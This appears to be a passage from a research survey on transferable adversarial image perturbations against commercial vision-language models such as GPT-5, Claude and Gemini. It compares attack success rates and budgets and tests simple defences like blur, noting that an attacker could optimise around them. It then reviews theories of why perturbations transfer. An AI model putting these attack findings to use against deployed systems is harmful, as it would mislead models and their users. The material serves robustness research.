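Human judgments give some support to the lower threshold. Three people judged 300 of the VISTA-Proxy descriptions without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. They accepted 77.7% as matching the target, while GPT-4o accepted 79.3% at a threshold of 0.3, and the human and GPT-4o verdicts agreed in 93.7% of cases. The people may have been generous about partial matches, but they accepted most of the descriptions that GPT-4o counted as successes.

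Attacks that fail can show how often the measure counts chance similarity as success. At a threshold of 0.3, four older attacks scored at most 9% on the six commercial models that Yuan and colleagues tested, so chance similarity explains little of the newer attacks' success there. On Gemma 3, an open Google model, the same four attacks scored between 54% and 68%. They had almost no effect on any other model, so GPT-4o was probably detecting similarities in Gemma's descriptions that the attacks did not cause.

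### Conflicting results for Claude

The two studies report very different success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6. At a threshold of 0.3, Yuan and colleagues report 77.0% for M-Attack and 82.2% for FOA-Attack, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9% and 20%. Both studies used a perturbation limit of 16/255, 300 steps, and pictures from the same two collections.

Chance cannot explain a gap this large, because with 100 pairs the 95% confidence interval around 9% runs from about 5% to 16%. The surrogates may have differed, or the two teams may have sent the pictures to Claude with different settings. Neither paper addresses the conflict. Running both sets of altered pictures through the same version of Claude would show whether the gap comes from the pictures or from the evaluation.

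Until someone does this, the results cannot show which company's models are more robust. The Claude models were the easiest of the six to mislead in the May study, but Claude was the hardest of the three in October. It is also uncertain how much an attacker gains by questioning a model first. On five open models, VISTA-Proxy averaged 69.4% and FOA-Attack 57.8%. On GPT-5, at a budget of 8/255, VISTA-Victim reached 82% and FOA-Attack 66%. The gain on Claude was much larger, but all the figures behind it, including the 19% without questions, come from the October tests, so it may depend on whatever made the older attacks fail there.

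### Smaller budgets and simple defences

Most of the targeted results depend on a budget of 16/255, which can leave visible texture. The table shows results at smaller budgets. The first row uses a threshold of 0.5, and the others use 0.3.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash (Yuan and colleagues) | 4.0% | 28.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 26% | 82% | 97% |
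| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 11% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy) | 1% | 5% | 70% |

Targeted attacks mostly fail with a perturbation of 4/255, which a casual viewer probably wouldn't notice. GPT-5 is the exception at 8/255, though that result uses the lenient threshold.

A slight blur is a surprisingly effective defence. Yuan and colleagues applied three simple defences to 100 altered pictures before sending them to the models. The first row below comes from a separate test of 100 pairs without a defence.

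| Defence | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Cropping to the central 90% and enlarging | 59% | 83% | 63% |
| Slight Gaussian blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

With this blur, each pixel keeps about 62% of its own value and takes the rest from its neighbours. The researchers argue that their gradient filter produces perturbations that resist such defences, but the large drop suggests that the attack still depends on fine detail. They did not report how the blur affects descriptions of unaltered pictures. An attacker who expected the blur could include it in the optimisation, as Athalye and colleagues did with random transformations.

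Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested defences on 50 pictures, with a threshold of 0.3. The attack success rate on GPT-5 was 94% without a defence and between 90% and 96% with JPEG compression or resizing. It fell to 64% when they replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and to 56% when they used the average instead.

They also uploaded 100 altered pictures by hand through the three services' ordinary web pages, which process images in unknown ways. They report 92% success, higher than the 79.3% average in their main test. They do not explain how they selected the pictures, so the result shows that the attack can work in normal use, but not how often it does.

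### The models tested so far

Letting a model reason before it answers offered little protection. In the May study, turning reasoning on changed the attack's success rate by less than three percentage points on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the model misreads the image first, so its reasoning starts from the wrong content.

Newer models were not consistently harder to mislead. The grounding-driven attack did about as well on GPT-5.4 as on the much older GPT-4o, but the May attack succeeded less often on Gemini 3 Flash (50.8%) than on Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.4%).

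The four 2026 papers measure attack success on OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4, Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google models up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 appears only in illustrated examples. None of the four papers includes results for the models these companies released in late 2026.

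## Why one model's perturbations fool another

Two separately trained networks have different weights and often different architectures, yet a perturbation computed on one frequently misleads the other. To explain this, researchers have looked for something the networks share. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the networks resemble the same linear classifier. Later researchers have looked at the training data, the gradients and the way networks store features.

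### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace transfer to patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks, scaled to average zero over the dataset. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

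$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\, f(x)\,\big] > 0 .$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but fails this stricter test. Suppose furriness has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label "cat", and the budget lets an attacker lower that by 0.1, which leaves an agreement of at least 0.7. A faint texture might have an agreement of 0.3, but if the same budget lets the attacker lower it by 0.5, the agreement can fall to −0.2, and the texture then indicates the wrong class.

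Ordinary training uses any feature that helps predict the label, including faint textures. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same faint textures, so a perturbation that reverses those textures for one network also reverses them for the others.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on nothing else that could help it:

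1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image towards that class with 100 steps of PGD and an L2 budget of 0.5, which is a typical change of about two brightness steps.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. The researchers picked the target class at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list. They also ran the experiment with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet classes into nine groups, such as dogs and birds. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

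| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the new networks had learned something real from the perturbations.

A weakness of the random version is that an attack towards "cat" may also make an image very slightly furrier. Even a faint trace of fur helps predict the new label, because the visible content is otherwise unrelated to it. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of this version's 88% accuracy.

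The fixed rule removes that problem. Every cat gets the label "deer" and every deer gets the label "dog", so a network that learns from visible shapes will label an ordinary deer "dog", while one that learns from the perturbations will label it "deer". On the CIFAR-10 test images, the new network chose the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class on the list 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The new network learned almost nothing from those perturbations, so it learned the shifted labels from the visible shapes.

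They also ran the reverse experiment, building training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images classified 85.4% of unaltered test pictures correctly, and about 48% under attack at an L2 budget of 0.25. A network trained the same way on the original images classified only 4.5% correctly under the same attack. The training data therefore affects robustness even when the training method stays the same.

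### The link between learning and transfer

If shared non-robust features cause transfer, an architecture that learns ResNet-50's features well should also be easily misled by ResNet-50's perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often ResNet-50's perturbations misled a normally trained network of the same architecture. This also held for targeted attacks.

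Five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture's general similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both figures even if non-robust features were not the cause. Perturbations that transfer reliably, but from which a new network learns nothing, would be strong evidence against this account.

It also leaves open what non-robust features look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are really features. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

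### Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, answered Ilyas and colleagues by building a different kind of perturbation. The target $f$ was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran trained ten more ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from fresh random starts and looked for a perturbation that moves only the target to the chosen class $y'$:

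$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\; L(f,\, x+\delta,\, y') + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\, x+\delta,\, y) .$$

The sum keeps the other ten networks predicting the true class $y$. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on another newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them. The last two columns of the table give how often a network trained on the relabelled images assigned ordinary test images to their true class and to the next class on the list.

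| Attack | Success on the target | Success on a new network | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Adversarial examples that fool one network and no other are easy to find, and they contain nothing that helps a new network recognise ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

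Nakkiran also showed that bugs can arise when the data contains no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

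In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link with transfer, because a perturbation built not to transfer was also useless for learning. On their chart of learning against transfer, the new point lies close to the existing trend line.

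That answers the transfer question well but leaves others open. Nakkiran's sum lowers the other networks' loss on the true class, so the perturbation may add patterns of that class as well as omit patterns of the chosen one. This would make the shifted labels easier to learn and could explain part of the drop in the "true class" column. Nakkiran's ordinary PGD results are also weaker than the original ones. Engstrom and colleagues cite the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features to visible ones, but in Nakkiran's test at 8/255 the visible features were preferred.

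### Gradient alignment and the two models' sensitivity

Whatever the source of transfer, an attacker would like to know which surrogate will work best. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, relate success to properties of the two models. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at the original image and $\hat{g}$ that of the surrogate's. With an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the best single step on the surrogate is $\varepsilon\,\hat{g}/\|\hat{g}\|_2$. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

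$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat{g}^{\top} g}{\|\hat{g}\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. Suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the surrogate's is (1, 0). The cosine is 0.6. With a budget of 0.1, the attack through the surrogate raises the target's loss by 0.3, while an attacker with the target's own gradient could raise it by 0.5.

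The length $\|g\|_2$ measures how sensitive the target is, and no choice of surrogate can change it. The cosine measures how well the surrogate suits that target. Demontis and colleagues add the variability of the surrogate, meaning how much its loss at an image changes when they retrain it on a different sample of the same data:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat{L}(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat{L}(x,y)\big]^2 .$$

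If the surrogate's loss has peaks that come and go with the sample, an attack may climb one that the target does not have.

They tested these quantities on handwritten eights and nines, training targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 digits. They made a simple and a complex version of each type of model, mostly by varying how strongly they penalised large weights. Simple targets resisted attacks better than complex targets of the same type, and simple surrogates transferred better on average. This still held when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training digits. Gradient alignment correlated significantly with how close a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. The same reasoning fits the good results of slightly robust surrogates, which have smoother losses.

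Sensitivity and variability are useful only for comparing models of the same type. The complex logistic classifier, for example, had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to mislead. The formula also assumes that the loss is nearly linear, which becomes less accurate as the perturbation budget grows.

In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, untargeted attacks transferred well between networks whose gradients were almost at right angles. These results don't necessarily conflict with the formula, because such gradients can still be much more closely aligned than random directions. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.003 with the gradient, so a cosine of 0.05 is about twenty times as large. The perturbations were also too big for a linear approximation to be reliable.

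A fair test of this account would compare how well perturbations from different surrogates transfer to one target at a small perturbation budget. If surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's regularly transferred worse, the formula would be missing something important. Even if the formula passes this test, it doesn't explain why separately trained networks have aligned gradients. Shared non-robust features could be one reason.

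### A boundary close to almost every image

Some explanations of adversarial examples do not depend on training. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) consider every possible image of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels and a fixed number of bits per value, and any rule that assigns each image a label. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that.

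Their theorem holds for every $c > 0$ and every interesting class. Fewer than a share $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in the class keep their label under all perturbations with an $L^p$ norm of up to

$$\big(2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n\big)^{1/\max(p,1)} .$$

For $p = 0$, the norm is the number of changed values. With $c = 2$ and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, changing at most 778 of the 150,528 values is enough to change the label for all but 0.07% of the images in the class. Two randomly chosen images differ in nearly every value, so the distance from one of these images to the boundary is at most about 0.5% of the typical distance between two images.

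The proof treats images as points on a network and links any two that differ in a single value. In such a network, any set of at most half the points has a very large boundary. If many images in a class were more than about $n$ links from the boundary, the points within that distance of them would outnumber the class.

A related theorem gives a tighter limit in the L2 norm. For images with $b$ bits per value, less than a fraction $2e^{-c^2/2}$ of the class keeps its label under all perturbations of size $c + 2n\sqrt{h}/2^b$. With 8 bits and $c = 4$, all but 0.07% of the images have a differently labelled image within a distance of 7.0. This distance is slightly more than a budget of 4/255 allows, and about 4% of the distance between two random images, which is 158.

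These results explain why adversarial examples exist, but not why they transfer. They guarantee that some nearby image has another label without giving its direction, and two classifiers could have their nearest boundaries in entirely different directions. Nakkiran's perturbations, for example, cross a boundary that is close for only one network.

The theorems also cover all possible images, almost all of which look like static, so every photograph ever taken could belong to the resistant 0.07%. The limits apply to human judgement too, yet people cope with most small perturbations. A classifier that kept its labels on most ImageNet pictures under every perturbation up to an L2 size well above 7 would not refute the proofs, but it would show that they have little to do with photographs. Ilyas and colleagues object to this family of explanations on similar grounds, pointing out that researchers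 have already trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets.

### Attacks on pixels and attacks on internal layers

If transfer comes from how networks respond to images, it should depend on where the attacker adds the perturbation. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares perturbing pixels with perturbing a network's internal activations.

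Two networks can give identical outputs but store their activations in different coordinates. Suppose the first computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations and $w$ the final weights. The second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, so the changes cancel. A perturbation of the pixels has the same effect on both outputs, but a perturbation $\delta$ of the activations changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$.

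If $Q$ is a random rotation, the second effect has the wrong sign half the time. For the best attack on a layer with 512 activations, its average magnitude is about 3.5% of the original effect's.

The experiment used ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed, all trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 images of one class and optimised a single perturbation to make the networks assign all of them to another chosen class. They attacked one, three, five or seven networks at a time and tested the perturbation on the rest.

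Perturbations of the pixels worked as well on new networks as on the networks used to make them, or slightly worse. Perturbations of internal layers worked on the networks used to make them but mostly failed on new ones. The first layer was a partial exception, and the networks' activations may not yet have diverged much there. Larger perturbations and more surrogates did not help internal attacks transfer.

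These results favour explanations in which networks learn similar responses to the same image patterns, as they would if they shared non-robust features. The results are evidence against the idea that separately trained networks store those patterns in the same internal coordinates. The embedding attacks on commercial models are consistent with this, because they use a surrogate's internal vectors to choose the perturbation but add it to the pixels.

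This support is limited, however. Networks can represent the same features along different internal axes, so inserting one network's internal perturbation into another was likely to fail under almost any theory. The perturbation limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit allowed changes of 64 brightness steps, enough to draw visible parts of the chosen class. The account would be wrong if internal perturbations often transferred between networks whose activations did not line up.

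### Many features in few dimensions

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. It can do so by giving features directions that are not quite at right angles, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The drawback is interference. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the network reads feature $j$ as

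$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, \big(v_j^{\top} v_i\big) ,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations. Ordinary images contain few features at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can raise many features together. If 200 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05, raising every one of them by 0.02 raises the reading of $j$ by 0.2.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small models to represent 100 features with 20 units and varied how often each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced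 superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized ResNet-18, so they measured it indirectly. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, reproduced the ResNet's activations more accurately when the ResNet had been adversarially trained. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But if adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so the result also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account.

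The relabelling experiment does not distinguish between the two accounts either. Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, which a new network can also learn from.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, apply the idea directly to transfer. They built a task in which the network has to pass evidence about many classes through a narrow layer. If $W$ is the matrix that maps the input to this layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions of two classes, the best L2 perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ is proportional to

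$$W^{\top}(w_k - w_j) .$$

PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, without using it. The cosine similarity between the PGD and formula perturbations was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. As the arrangement of features in different models became more alike, transfer rose from 5% to 98%. Correlations in the training data shaped this arrangement, which is a reason to expect models trained on similar data to share it.

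This is compatible with the failure of internal attacks to transfer between ResNet-18s. Rotating all the directions in a layer changes its coordinates but not the angles between features, so the interference stays the same. Two networks can therefore be vulnerable to the same pixel changes even if a perturbation copied from one network's layer does not work in the other's.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in vision transformers trained on small photographs, mostly after adding a narrow layer before the class scores. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the evidence from deep networks less direct than the evidence from toy models.

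Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of threes and sevens is evidence against superposition as the only cause. It had no hidden layer in which to pack features, yet FGSM misled it, though with a large perturbation. A good test for deep networks would compare networks trained on the same images but with different amounts of room for features. If the networks with more room had much less interference but were just as easy to mislead, superposition could not be the main cause.
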